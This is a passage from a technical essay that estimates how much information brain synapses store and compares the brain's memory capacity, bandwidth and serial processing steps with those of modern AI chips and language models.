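The dispute is about which synapses count as sharing a history. The rat pairs were within a few micrometres of each other on one dendrite, while half the mouse pairs were more than 46 micrometres apart, often on different branches. If each branch adjusts its synapses according to local activity, distant synapses could differ because each stores something different. Samavat and colleagues make a similar argument in the dentate gyrus study. Dorkenwald and colleagues also allow for local signals, and their two-state pattern disappeared when they included synapses from other types of neuron. A larger set of close pairs in the cortex, all from known cell types, would help settle the dispute.

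### Multiplying out to a whole brain

The total for a brain is the number of synapses times the bits in each:

| Basis for bits per synapse | Bits | Total for 100 trillion synapses | Total for a quadrillion synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse visual cortex, small or large only | 0.8 | 10 terabytes | 100 terabytes |
| Rat dentate gyrus, before stimulation | 2 | 25 terabytes | 250 terabytes |
| Spine sizes across mammals | 1.9–3.4 | 24–43 terabytes | 240–430 terabytes |
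| Rat hippocampus, area CA1 | 4.1–4.6 | 51–57 terabytes | 510–570 terabytes |

The number of synapses in the brain is less certain than the number of bits each one stores. *On human nanoscale synaptome* considers brains with 30 to 138 billion neurons and 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron, which gives totals from 30 trillion to 4 quadrillion synapses. It is also doubtful that a single value for bits per synapse applies to the whole brain. Spines in the cerebellum, for instance, are much more uniform in size than those in the cortex, so their sizes can carry less information.

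Several openly released AI models have around a trillion weights. At 4 bits per weight, such a model takes up half a terabyte and fits into the memory of two Rubin GPUs. A brain with 100 trillion synapses at 4.1 bits each would store about 100 times as much as the model, which would fill the memory of about 200 GPUs. At 0.8 bits per synapse, the brain would store 20 times as much as the model, enough to fill 35 GPUs.

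A couple of large hard disks could also hold 50 terabytes, though not where the computation happens.

### What a network can retrieve

A synapse with 24 distinguishable sizes may give the brain fewer than 4 usable bits. The mathematician Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that an artificial neuron can learn arbitrary yes-or-no answers for only about two input patterns per weight, even if each weight can take infinitely many values. Each answer is one bit, so the neuron can store only about 2 bits per weight.

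Real synapses are also hard to read. Because release is a matter of chance, a single spike reveals little about a synapse's strength. If p is the chance that a spike causes a release, averaging the outcomes to within a coefficient of variation CV takes

(1 − p) / (p × CV²)

spikes. With a release chance of 20% and the original figure of 0.083, that is about 580 spikes, or almost ten minutes at one spike per second. Bartol and colleagues used this calculation to show how long a synapse must average its activity to set its size so precisely, but reading the strength back from its responses would take about as long. A neuron reduces the problem by adding up thousands of synapses, since their random errors partly cancel. That makes the sum reliable, but it does not let the neuron look up the exact value held in one synapse.

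Adding up bits across synapses also assumes that each synapse stores different information. The matched pairs violate this assumption. If two synapses have the same strength because they share a history, the second adds almost no information. Such pairs are fairly rare, but any learning rule that makes synapses resemble one another also lowers the total.

Growing and removing synapses can raise the total. Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues (2014), in *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia*, modelled networks that learn this way. In one example, two groups of seven neurons have 49 possible connections between them. After learning, 21 of these are silent, and removing them leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The network then stores the same information in 28 synapses instead of 49, so the information per synapse rises by 75%. A brain that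 replaces its silent synapses with new ones elsewhere can store further memories in the new ones.

Both the location and the strength of a synapse can therefore carry information. Suppose synapses form at one in five of the places where an axon passes close enough to a dendrite. The choice of places could then carry up to 3.6 bits per synapse, which is comparable with the estimates for synapse size. Memory may also use mechanisms outside synapses. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* describes storage in synaptic strengths as the hypothesis that has guided the field since the second half of the twentieth century, and the totals above are based on that hypothesis.

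Counting memories is also different from counting bits. *The storage and recall of memories in the hippocampo-cortical system* describes a model of the hippocampal area CA3 that can complete a stored pattern of activity from a fragment. The number of patterns it can retrieve is proportional to the number of adjustable synapses on each neuron, and grows as each pattern uses a smaller share of the neurons. Sparser patterns each contain less information, so a network can hold many more memories without storing many more bits.

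### What people remember

Measuring what people have learned avoids these questions about synapses. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes the best-known attempt, published by the psychologist Thomas Landauer in 1986. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes to days later, they took tests, often with true-or-false or multiple-choice questions that could detect even a vague memory. Comparing their scores with those of people who had never seen or heard the material showed how much came from memory rather than guessing.

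Dividing the information retained by the time spent studying gave about 2 bits a second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime this adds up to somewhat more than a billion bits, or a few hundred megabytes, and Merkle considers the estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten. (Von Neumann had arrived at 10²⁰ bits by counting every nerve impulse in a lifetime.)

Language takes up little of this. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimate that an average English-speaking adult has learned 12.5 million bits about the language's sounds, words, meanings, word frequencies and grammar. Learning that much over 18 years would take about 1,900 bits a day, or 16 minutes a day at Landauer's rate. The block of mouse cortex that Dorkenwald and colleagues imaged was a quarter of a millimetre long and contained 3.2 million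 synapses. At 4.1 bits each, those synapses could hold about 13 million bits, slightly more than the estimate for an adult's knowledge of English.

Behavioural tests can miss much of what people remember, because they measure only the information needed to pass. In an experiment by Lionel Standing and two colleagues, people saw 2,560 photographs for 5 or 10 seconds each and later picked the familiar one from a pair about 90% of the time. About 2.3 bits per photograph, or under a kilobyte for the whole collection, would be enough for that score. With that much information, a person could recognise every old picture while mistaking one new picture in five for an old one. People who can describe some of the photographs obviously remember more than that.

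Landauer's study also left out skills such as riding a bicycle. Landauer (1988) made this restriction explicit in the title of a follow-up, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. The psychologist Paul Reber raised a similar point about the 2015 synapse study in Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold*. He said that the brain's information includes how to speak, move and feel emotions, and that nobody really knows how to get from synaptic strengths to such processes. Byrnes's ceilings of 10 and 100 gigabytes for everything an adult has learned leave more room for such things, though even the higher one is only about 1/500 of the 51-terabyte total.

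Landauer's estimate of a billion bits is about 400,000 times smaller than that total. One possible explanation is that most of the capacity is spare, in which case the brain has ample room for memorising. At 2 bits a second, filling 51 terabytes would take 6.5 million years. The other explanation is that the brain needs many synapses to store one bit reliably and make it easy to find. If a billion bits occupied the whole brain, each would take up 100,000 synapses, so even a little memorising would tie up many of them. The truth probably lies well between these extremes, since much of the brain's capacity must serve perception, movement and other abilities that Landauer did not test.

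### A lifetime of input

Jacob Cannell, who argues that the brain operates close to the physical limits of efficiency, suggests that its memory is sized to hold a lifetime of sensory input. He estimates that the senses deliver about a million bits a second after nearly lossless compression, and that people lived about a billion seconds (32 years) through most of history, which gives 10¹⁵ bits. The brain's roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, at about 5 bits each, also store about 10¹⁵ bits. Cannell thinks the match is probably not a coincidence, because a learning machine needs to store at least the history of what it has observed.

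The main objection is that brains discard most of that sensory input within moments and keep only a small, heavily processed part of it. Multiplying the input rate by the length of a life therefore overestimates how much they store. The calculation should use the rate of retention instead. At Landauer's figure of 2 bits a second, a person retains 2 billion bits over a billion seconds, which is 500,000 times too few for the match.

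The choice of input rate matters almost as much. Zheng and Meister's rate for the senses would give at least 10¹⁸ bits, while their rate for behaviour would give only 10¹⁰. Cannell's assumption about compression gives a rate between these two that happens to fit.

These objections don't rule out a weaker version of the idea. Learning from a stream of experience can require many adjustable connections even if the learner never stores the stream, because the connections have to capture its patterns. But then we have no reason to expect the number of stored bits to equal the number received. The match would be better evidence if it held across species, so that among animals with similar senses, those that live longer had proportionally more synaptic storage.

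### The genome's smaller budget

A brain's starting design has to come largely from its genes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four kinds and so holds 2 bits, which makes about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, in all. The 51 terabytes of synaptic strengths is nearly 70,000 times as much. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so recording the brain's wiring, with a target for each of 100 trillion synapses, would take 600,000 times the capacity of the genome.

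The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. Since the genome cannot specify each connection, it has to encode rules for growing them, such as which types of cell connect and over what distance. The same rules can build similar circuits across the cortex. The genome also has to describe the rest of the body, and natural selection seems to maintain only a small part of its sequence, so the information available to specify the brain is well below 6 billion bits.

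This favors innate structure with a short description, as a simplicity prior would, even if storage for learned information is plentiful. Hubinger's argument about memory and speed therefore applies best to what people learn after birth. He also suggests that human values may depend on details hard-coded into the brain, and those details would have to fit within the same limit. That rules out a long innate list of responses to particular situations but leaves room for a great deal of detail. For example, the full table of two-digit products, at 140,000 bits, would take up about 0.002% of the genome.

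The bottleneck separates innate from learned structure more sharply on some estimates of learning than on others. The genome is much smaller than the brain's synaptic capacity, and Byrnes's 10 gigabytes is still about 13 times the genome's size. But the genome could hold Landauer's billion bits six times over, so if his figure captured most of what people learn, the genome could hold more information than a lifetime of learning adds.

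## Reading the weights: memory bandwidth in the brain and in AI chips

Hubinger's argument works only if the brain's memory is fast to access as well as large. A stored answer saves no time if fetching it takes longer than working it out. When AI chips run language models, they often spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. A brain avoids this wait because its synapses process information where it is stored. The size of this advantage depends on how one counts the brain's bandwidth, and two common methods give results that differ by a factor of a thousand.

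### Why a chip reads its weights again for every token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce the next token, the chip turns the latest one into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, multiplying it by each layer's weights. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token, and the program picks one.

The chip doesn't have enough memory near its arithmetic units to hold all these weights. Google's TPU 8i, a chip for running AI models, has 384 megabytes of on-chip memory (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*), while a model with 100 billion 8-bit weights takes up 100 gigabytes. The chip therefore fetches the first layer's weights from its main memory, uses them, and overwrites them with the weights of later layers. It has to fetch them again for the next token. It can't work on several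 future tokens during one fetch, because each token's calculation starts from the token before it.

According to NVIDIA's specifications, the Rubin GPU's main memory delivers 19.2 terabytes a second, so reading 100 gigabytes of weights takes 5.2 milliseconds. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, so each token takes 200 billion operations. The chip can do 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, so the arithmetic takes only 0.011 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time, and faster arithmetic would not get the model past 192 tokens a second.

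Reading a prompt is much more efficient because the whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can fetch a weight once and apply it to every token. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, say that arithmetic often limits this phase and that training is similar.

Designers can also reduce how much the chip has to read. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the reading time, and Gupta and Mugazambi give the bandwidth bottleneck as a reason for adding 4-bit arithmetic to the TPU 8t, Google's training chip. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its weights into separate blocks ("experts") and uses only a few blocks for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 256 experts. The chip still has to store all the weights, but it reads only the active ones.

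Buying more bandwidth is expensive. Ma and Patterson report that the stacked memory in AI chips became 35% more expensive between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, while ordinary memory chips roughly halved in price between 2022 and 2025. They also report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 while bandwidth rose 17-fold, and they expect the gap to keep growing. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* describes an exception. It calls the MI455X, which has 2.9 times the bandwidth of the MI355X, a rare chip that offers more bandwidth per unit of arithmetic than its predecessor.

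### Sharing each read among many users

A company with many users can process their conversations in batches. The chip fetches each weight once and applies it to the next token of every conversation in the batch. With 100 users, the 100-gigabyte model still takes 5.2 milliseconds to read, and the arithmetic takes 1.1 milliseconds, so in principle each user gets the same 192 tokens a second as a single user. On a Rubin GPU, the batch can grow to about 456 conversations before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading.

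The figures AMD publishes for the MI455X give a similar limit, about 430. With 4-bit weights, the limit is about 480 for Google's training chip and 290 for its TPU 8i, because Google gave the TPU 8i more bandwidth per unit of arithmetic. ServeTheHome reports that Google said at Hot Chips 2026, a chip designers' conference, that it did this because running models takes more memory per unit of computing than training them.

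Batching does not let users share every memory read. Each conversation has its own stored record of earlier tokens, which grows as the conversation gets longer. If each of 100 users has a gigabyte of such data, the chip has to read 200 gigabytes instead of 100 to give each user one more token. Mixture of experts also makes batching less effective, because different tokens use different experts. If each token uses 8 of 256 experts, each expert gets on average one token in 32, so the batch has to contain about 14,600 tokens for each expert to process as many as the single model did with a batch of 456.

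A brain has only one stream of experience to process, so it has nothing to batch. A chip that served one person would likewise have to read its weights for that person alone, and storing weights where they are used helps most in this case.

### Two ways to count the brain's bandwidth

Suppose a brain has 100 trillion synapses, each of which stores 5 bits and receives one spike a second. If a synapse counts as read only when a spike arrives, the brain reads

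10¹⁴ × 1 × 5 = 5 × 10¹⁴ bits per second,

or 62.5 terabytes per second. Four Rubin GPUs have more bandwidth than that, and so do three of AMD's MI455X.

Other estimates of brain activity do not change the comparison much. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* puts the number of spikes crossing synapses at between 0.18 and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ a second, which at 5 bits each is 11 to 400 terabytes a second. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes a second gives 6 to 625 terabytes a second. A single rack of 72 Rubin GPUs can read 1,400 terabytes a second, and AMD's equivalent can read 1,670, so either has more bandwidth than a brain on any of these estimates.

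The other way of counting treats every synapse as available in every millisecond, which is about the shortest interval between two spikes from one neuron. That gives

10¹⁴ × 1,000 × 5 = 5 × 10¹⁷ bits per second,

or 62,500 terabytes per second. It would take about 3,300 Rubin GPUs, or 45 racks, to match this.

The claim that the brain has far more memory bandwidth than AI hardware depends on the second count, which treats a synapse as read even when no spike arrives. This is an odd use of "read", because without a spike the synapse's strength has no effect on the next neuron. Still, a silent input is also information, and a chip's bandwidth includes weights that it reads only to multiply by zero. The brain also does not have the energy to use all its synapses at that rate. Carlsmith cites an estimate by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie that an average of 13 spikes a second per neuron would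 take more energy than the whole body normally uses.

The first count is therefore the better measure of how much the brain reads. The second is mainly a reminder that the brain can use any small set of synapses in any millisecond, wherever they are. Chips are bad at such scattered access. According to Ma and Patterson, the memory used in the latest AI chips returns 32 bytes at a time, which is 64 weights of 4 bits. A program that needs only one of them wastes the other 63. Reading 32 bytes for each of 10¹⁴ spikes a second would take 3,200 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, about as much as 170 Rubin GPUs provide.

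A programmer could avoid most of that waste by storing all of a neuron's outgoing synapses together, since they all receive the spike when the neuron fires. But the chip would then also have to read an address for the neuron each synapse leads to. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, so each 5-bit strength becomes a 42-bit record, and the total memory traffic is 525 terabytes a second, which would take about 27 GPUs. The chip would still have to add each result to the right neuron's voltage, and those additions are scattered across memory too. Imitating a brain's actual pattern of activity would therefore probably take tens or hundreds of GPUs. A network designed for chips could avoid scattered memory access by using its weights in a regular order.

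### How often each system reads its whole memory

Bandwidth divided by capacity is the number of times a system can read its whole memory in a second. The table uses the same 100-trillion-synapse brain and includes NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU, a chip with a very small, very fast memory. The figures in the last two rows come from Ma and Patterson. High Bandwidth Flash is a proposed stack of flash memory, the kind used in phones and memory cards, and DDR5 is the ordinary memory in recent computers.

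| System | Capacity (terabytes) | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Full reads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, counting spikes | 62.5 | 62.5 | 1 |
| Brain, counting every millisecond | 62.5 | 62,500 | 1,000 |
| NVIDIA Rubin GPU | 0.288 | 19.2 | 67 |
| AMD MI455X | 0.432 | 23.3 | 54 |
| Google TPU 8i | 0.288 | 8.6 | 30 |
| NVIDIA Groq 3 LPU | 0.0005 | 150 | 300,000 |
| High Bandwidth Flash stack | 0.512 | 1.6 | 3 |
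| DDR5 module | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.8 |

If we use spikes to count memory reads, a brain reads through its memory about as often as an ordinary computer does, and far less often than an AI chip. Its total memory bandwidth is large because it has so much memory.

At the other extreme, two racks of Groq chips, with 256 chips each, have more bandwidth than the brain even on the larger count, but only 256 gigabytes of this fast memory in total. Ma and Patterson recall that Groq and another company, Cerebras, first tried to build AI chips with on-chip memory alone. Language models soon became too large for it, and both companies had to add slower external memory. NVIDIA now sells its Groq racks for use alongside Rubin GPUs.

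Hubinger's argument depends on how much memory a program can read per dependent step. At 1,000 steps a second, a brain reads 62.5 gigabytes per step, even counting only spikes. A Rubin GPU reads about 19 kilobytes per clock tick, roughly three million times less. Counting only spikes therefore weakens the claim that brains have more bandwidth than chips, but it still strongly supports the claim that a brain can read a lot of memory in the time it takes to perform another step.

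However, a language model does not take a new dependent step at every tick. If the 100-gigabyte model has 100 equal layers, the chip must read a gigabyte, or 1% of the weights, for each layer before it can start the next. A brain uses about 0.1% of its synapses in a millisecond and 1% in ten milliseconds. By this measure, a language model uses its memory much as a brain does. Its chip could do long chains of calculation on small amounts of data, but that does not guarantee that anyone will train a program that does so.

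### Fitting a brain-sized network onto GPUs

In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Cannell argued that one GPU from 2021 could do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. About 1,000 GPUs could hold the network, and together they could run about 1,000 copies of it at once.

Cannell's estimate of 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses at 5 bits each comes to 125 terabytes. NVIDIA's largest GPU in 2021 held 80 gigabytes, so storing the network would have taken about 1,560 of them. It would now take 434 Rubin GPUs, which fill about six racks, or 289 of AMD's MI455X, which fill about four. These counts depend heavily on the estimate of the brain's memory, and the synapse-based estimates would fill from 35 to about 2,050 Rubin GPUs.

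The number of copies depends on how often each one updates. The 434 GPUs can read all their weights 67 times a second, so if every update uses every weight, no copy can make more than 67 updates a second, compared with 100 in Cannell's example. In the time a GPU takes to read a 5-bit weight, it can apply that weight about 285 times with 8-bit arithmetic, or about 570 times with 4-bit arithmetic. The cluster can therefore run 285 or 570 copies about as fast as it can run one. Cannell's ratio of one copy per GPU still holds to within a factor of two, even though the number of GPUs has fallen by more than two thirds since 2021.

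All these copies have to use the same weights. If each one learned only from its own experience, their weights would diverge and each copy would need another 434 GPUs. Cannell's proposal avoids this by having about 1,000 simulated agents train one shared model. People can't pool their learning this way, and each person needs a complete set of synapses.

### Operations per second

Estimates of how much arithmetic a brain does involve the same choice between counting spikes and counting milliseconds. In 2020 Carlsmith thought it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's abilities. He started from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes crossing synapses each second.

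He allowed one operation per spike at the low end, to add the synapse's strength to the next neuron's voltage, and 100 at the high end, to cover more complicated effects such as how a synapse's influence rises and fades over several milliseconds. He noted that some brain simulations instead update every synapse every millisecond. That takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, which must then be multiplied by the number of operations per update to get the total.

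Cannell thought this range much too wide. He counted one to ten operations for each synaptic event and about half an event per second at each synapse, which gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second. The estimate in the 2025 paper on the brain as a neuromorphic computer is far higher, so later work has not narrowed the range.

Arithmetic is the easiest of these resources to match. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough, and he guessed that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough. One Rubin GPU does 1.75 × 10¹⁶ 8-bit operations a second, and six exceed the top of his range. For a brain with 100 trillion synapses, one GPU can do more than enough arithmetic even if each spike takes 100 operations, but it takes four GPUs to match the brain's bandwidth if we count only spikes, and 217 to hold its synapses.

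### One weight in many places

Many image-recognition networks are convolutional. They have small filters, each perhaps 3 weights high and 3 wide, and apply each filter at every position in the image. If there are a million positions, the chip reads a filter's nine weights and uses each of them a million times. Like batching, this suits a chip because it can do many calculations with each weight it reads from memory.

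A synapse can act only on signals between the two cells it connects. To apply the filter everywhere at once, a brain would need a separate copy at each position, which would take 9 million synapses. Cannell says that such weight sharing is difficult or impossible for a slow processor that keeps its weights in place, and he treats this limit as a handicap for the brain when he compares how much brains and machines learn from the same data.

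Storing the filter's copies is a smaller problem for the brain than learning them. Nine million synapses are less than a ten-millionth of the brain's total, so a brain could easily hold thousands of such filters. But in a convolutional network, one image provides a million examples for each of the nine weights, and whatever the network learns in one corner of the image applies everywhere. With separate synapses, each copy of the filter has to learn from what appears at its own position.

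This may not matter much for common features such as edges, because they appear everywhere and the eyes are open all day. Cannell points out that networks with only local connections, trained on natural images, learn early filters like those in the brain's first visual area. The genome can also help by building similar circuits at every position. The handicap should be greatest for rare things. A learner that has seen an unfamiliar letter only at the left edge of its view would have little reason to recognise it at the right edge.

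Brains can get around this by reusing the same synapses over time. Someone who moves their eyes to look straight at a letter processes it with the synapses that handle the centre of the view, wherever the letter was. A person listening to a sentence can likewise use many of the same synapses for each word. But each reuse takes another step, and applying one filter to a million positions in turn, at a millisecond each, would take almost 17 minutes. A brain this slow has time for only a few eye movements a second, and it has to rely on separate copies of the filter for everything else.

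This gives a more specific prediction than the general argument about memory and speed. Brains should tend to learn separate solutions for separate places, which should agree only where experience or inborn structure makes them. Cannell cites no experiment on this. One test would be to train people to notice a faint pattern in one part of their view while they keep their eyes still, then measure how much of the skill carries over to another part.

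### What the hardware does to the design of networks

Engineers who put small processors inside memory chips face some of the same constraints as the brain. Ma and Patterson say that such chips offer five to ten times the usual bandwidth per watt. But each processor can reach only 32 to 64 megabytes of memory, so programmers have to cut a language model into many small pieces that rarely need to exchange data. Ma and Patterson have found this too hard for large models in data centres. They prefer to put processors and memory on separate chips very close together, which allows pieces about a thousand times larger.

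A neuron with 6,000 synapses of 5 bits holds about 4 kilobytes, so the brain divides its memory into pieces thousands of times smaller still. Each neuron exchanges data with thousands of others through its own wires, which take up much of the brain's volume. Weights are therefore easy to access, but communication between neurons takes a lot of resources, which favours programs that keep most of their signals local.

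Dense grids of numbers suit chips because a weight's position in the grid shows which input and output it connects. A grid for every possible pair of 86 billion neurons would have about 7 × 10²¹ entries, and a brain with 100 trillion synapses would fill only one in 74 million of them. The alternative is to store only the nonzero weights, each with an address. If the weights take 4 bits and the addresses 16, this saves memory only when more than four fifths of the grid is empty. For a moderately sparse network, it is often more efficient to store the zeros and multiply by them.

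Network designs have changed to suit these hardware limits. Transformers, the design behind most language models, process all the tokens of a prompt together, so the chip can use each weight it reads for many tokens. Older recurrent networks had to process tokens in order, as a listener does. Mixture-of-experts models skip most of their weights for any given token, as the brain does, but they skip them in large blocks so that the remaining arithmetic is still dense. Google built a separate unit into its TPU 8t for the scattered lookups that remain.

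In AI, these pressures act mostly on the engineers who choose a network's structure. After that, the chip reads each weight whether or not it is useful, so training the network to ignore a weight would not save any reading. Evolution may have shaped the brain's structure in a similar way, and most of the pressures in this comparison could have acted then, without influencing what a person learns. The lack of weight sharing is an exception because it limits how far each new experience can change the brain's response in other places.

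## Recognising a picture in 150 milliseconds: how many steps in a row the brain can take

Within about 150 milliseconds of seeing an unfamiliar photograph, a person can tell whether it contains an animal. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, measured this by flashing photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asking people to respond only if they saw an animal. Participants got about 94% right, with a median reaction time of 445 milliseconds.

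Preparing and making the movement takes up much of that time, so the team also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. They averaged the recordings over many trials to cancel activity unrelated to the picture. At electrodes over the front of the head, the averages for pictures with and without animals were alike at first and separated after roughly 150 milliseconds. By then the brain must have done enough visual processing to tell the two kinds of picture apart.

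In 2001, Rufin VanRullen and Simon Thorpe tested whether the signals differed only because animal photographs tend to have different colours and textures. They asked people to look for animals in some rounds and vehicles in others, so the same picture was sometimes a target and sometimes not. The type of picture affected the signal from about 75 milliseconds, but whether it was a target affected the signal only from about 150. In a later review, VanRullen puts the first object-selective responses at about 100 milliseconds in a monkey's temporal cortex, where the main pathway for recognising objects ends, and at 150 to 170 milliseconds in human scalp recordings.

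Before the brain can recognise a picture, a signal has to pass through the retina, a relay in the middle of the brain and several areas of cortex. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell allows about 10 milliseconds per step for a neuron to collect a few spikes and pass a signal on, which leaves time for about 15 steps in 150 milliseconds. At 5 milliseconds per step the count would be 30, and it could hardly exceed 150, because a neuron needs about a millisecond between spikes. Most neurons along the way have time to fire only once or twice, so Thorpe and his colleagues argued that signals must mostly travel in one direction, with little time for feedback.

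Practice does not shorten the process. Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001), in *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, trained people on a set of photographs for three weeks, and they categorised new scenes as fast as the familiar ones. If the brain could skip stages by fetching a stored answer for a familiar picture, the familiar ones should have been faster. Anatomy probably fixes the number of stages. If so, a brain with time for 15 stages can't use a 1,000-stage method at a glance, even if its other preferences favour that method.

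### Two older arguments

Von Neumann's *The Computer and the Brain* (1958) compared neurons with the vacuum tubes and transistors of his day. Neurons were far smaller and used far less energy, but were at least ten thousand times slower. He concluded that an efficient natural machine would do many things at once, while an efficient artificial one would do fewer at a time and more in sequence. He also warned that the two arrangements are not freely interchangeable, because some steps need the results of earlier ones, and doing parallel work in sequence takes extra memory for the intermediate results.

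His other argument was about accuracy. Neurons represent quantities to only two or three decimal digits, and small errors grow over a long calculation, so he expected the brain's methods to use fewer successive steps than ordinary mathematics does. If each step has a 1% chance of ruining the result, a chain of 15 steps succeeds 86% of the time, but a chain of 1,000 succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. Extra time makes up for slow steps, but it doesn't prevent these failures unless the brain can check and correct its intermediate results.

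Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used the timing argument to set a general limit in *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982). A neuron takes a few milliseconds per step, and people perform complicated acts in a few hundred milliseconds, so those acts must take fewer than about a hundred steps in a row. AI programs at the time needed millions. Feldman and Ballard used this "hundred-step" limit to argue for models of the mind made of many simple units working at once. The animal experiment tightened the limit for one task, using a brain signal instead of a reaction time.

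Having few steps in a row does not limit the total amount of work. If 100 trillion spikes cross synapses each second, 15 trillion cross in 150 milliseconds, or about a trillion per step.

### How much faster a chip is

By clock rate, a chip is about a million times faster than a neuron, and signals travel about a million times faster in its wires than in the fastest axons. But a chip takes many clock ticks to compute each layer of an artificial neural network, so its clock rate is a poor guide to how quickly the network runs.

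The 100-gigabyte language model from the comparison of memory bandwidth makes a better test. A Rubin GPU needs at least 5.2 milliseconds to read the model's weights and produce a token. If the model has 100 layers, each takes 52 microseconds, or about 52,000 ticks. That is a calculated best case. A service that wrote 100 tokens a second with the same model would take 100 microseconds per layer. Two of NVIDIA's Groq chips, which keep weights in very fast on-chip memory, could in principle share a layer and read it in 3.3 microseconds, ignoring the time they need to exchange results.

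| Step | Time per step | Steps in 150 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of neurons | 10 milliseconds | 15 |
| Shortest gap between a neuron's spikes | 1 millisecond | 150 |
| Network layer on a Rubin GPU | 52 microseconds | 2,900 |
| Network layer on Groq chips | 3.3 microseconds | 45,000 |
| Tick of a chip's clock | 1 nanosecond | 150 million |

Measured in layers, the GPU is therefore about 190 times faster than the brain, and the Groq chips are about 3,000 times faster. This comparison is still rough, because each layer of a language model contains several multiplications that must be done in sequence, and one brain stage may also involve more than one sequential step.

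This weakens one of the numbers behind Hubinger's argument. If we measure serial speed by clock rate, the brain's ratio of memory to serial speed is about 200 million times the GPU's, but this falls to about 40,000 times if we count stages and layers instead. That is still a big gap, but most of the original one came from counting clock ticks that a neural network can't use as separate steps.

The brain and the language model are even closer in the number of steps they take per word. Someone speaking 200 words a minute has 300 milliseconds for each word, enough for 30 stages. The language model uses 100 layers for each token, and most words are one or two tokens.

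Chips keep their full speed advantage when they run ordinary step-by-step programs. An AI model or a person with a laptop can use that speed by writing and running a program.

### What a fixed number of layers cannot do

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone reads out a list of swaps, such as "first and third", then "second and fifth". A person can work out where each cup ends up by following the swaps one at a time, which takes one step per swap.

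A parallel machine needs fewer steps in a row, because it can combine each pair of neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, then combine pairs of those, and so on. A list of 1,000 swaps takes ten rounds, because each round halves the list. A lookup table could give the answer in one step, but with ten possible swaps at each point it would need 10¹⁰⁰⁰ entries.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, as long as the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The circuits may use gates that switch on when most of their inputs are on, much as a simple neuron does. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can't solve anything outside TC⁰. David Chiang extended the result in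 *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) to far more precision than any real machine uses. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is right, the cup problem lies outside TC⁰.

A single sweep of signals through 15 stages of neurons also has a fixed depth, so it should face a similar limit. But the theorems assume that inputs can grow without limit, which real inputs can't. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) calculates how long an input a given number of layers can handle for regular languages. These are problems that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading symbols in order, as in the cup problem. The paper's construction handles up to 107 symbols with 32 layers and 440,000 with 80, because every four extra layers double the length. The same formula gives only five symbols for 15 layers.

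That is what their method guarantees, and a better-designed network might do more. In their experiments, though, the depth networks needed to learn hard problems of this kind closely matched the theory. Making a network wider is a very inefficient substitute for depth, because the width would have to grow faster than any power of the input's length.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) covers harder problems, for which even the halving trick fails. It compares them to a difficult sudoku, where each blank depends on the others, while in an easy one a person could fill in many blanks at once. Another example is predicting where a set of billiard balls will be after many collisions. A shallow network would need exponentially many weights to solve such problems, and an exponentially large amount of data to learn them. Liu and colleagues hypothesise that planning,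 mathematical reasoning and physical prediction all contain problems like this, so progress on them needs longer chains of computation as well as more parallel hardware.

They also point out two gaps in the argument. A problem can be serial in its worst cases while most everyday cases are easy, and a parallel method may give an approximate answer that is good enough. Both gaps matter for brains, because a person catching a ball doesn't need an exact simulation of its flight, and few situations other than billiards depend on a long series of exact collisions.

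Brains can also spread a long calculation over time. Liu and his colleagues discuss video models that have to predict what happens to an object while it is hidden. A model that keeps a record of the object's position and speed can update it once per frame, while one that loses the record has to replay everything since the object was last visible. A brain that watches a scene for ten seconds has time for about 1,000 stages of updating, so its conclusions from the next glance can depend on a chain of many more than 15 stages.

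### Longer looks and longer thoughts

The main objection to drawing large conclusions from the animal experiment is that brain areas send signals back as well as forward, and people can think about one problem for hours. An hour contains 360,000 stages of 10 milliseconds. The hundred-step limit therefore applies to a glance or another quick act, but not to everything a person can work out.

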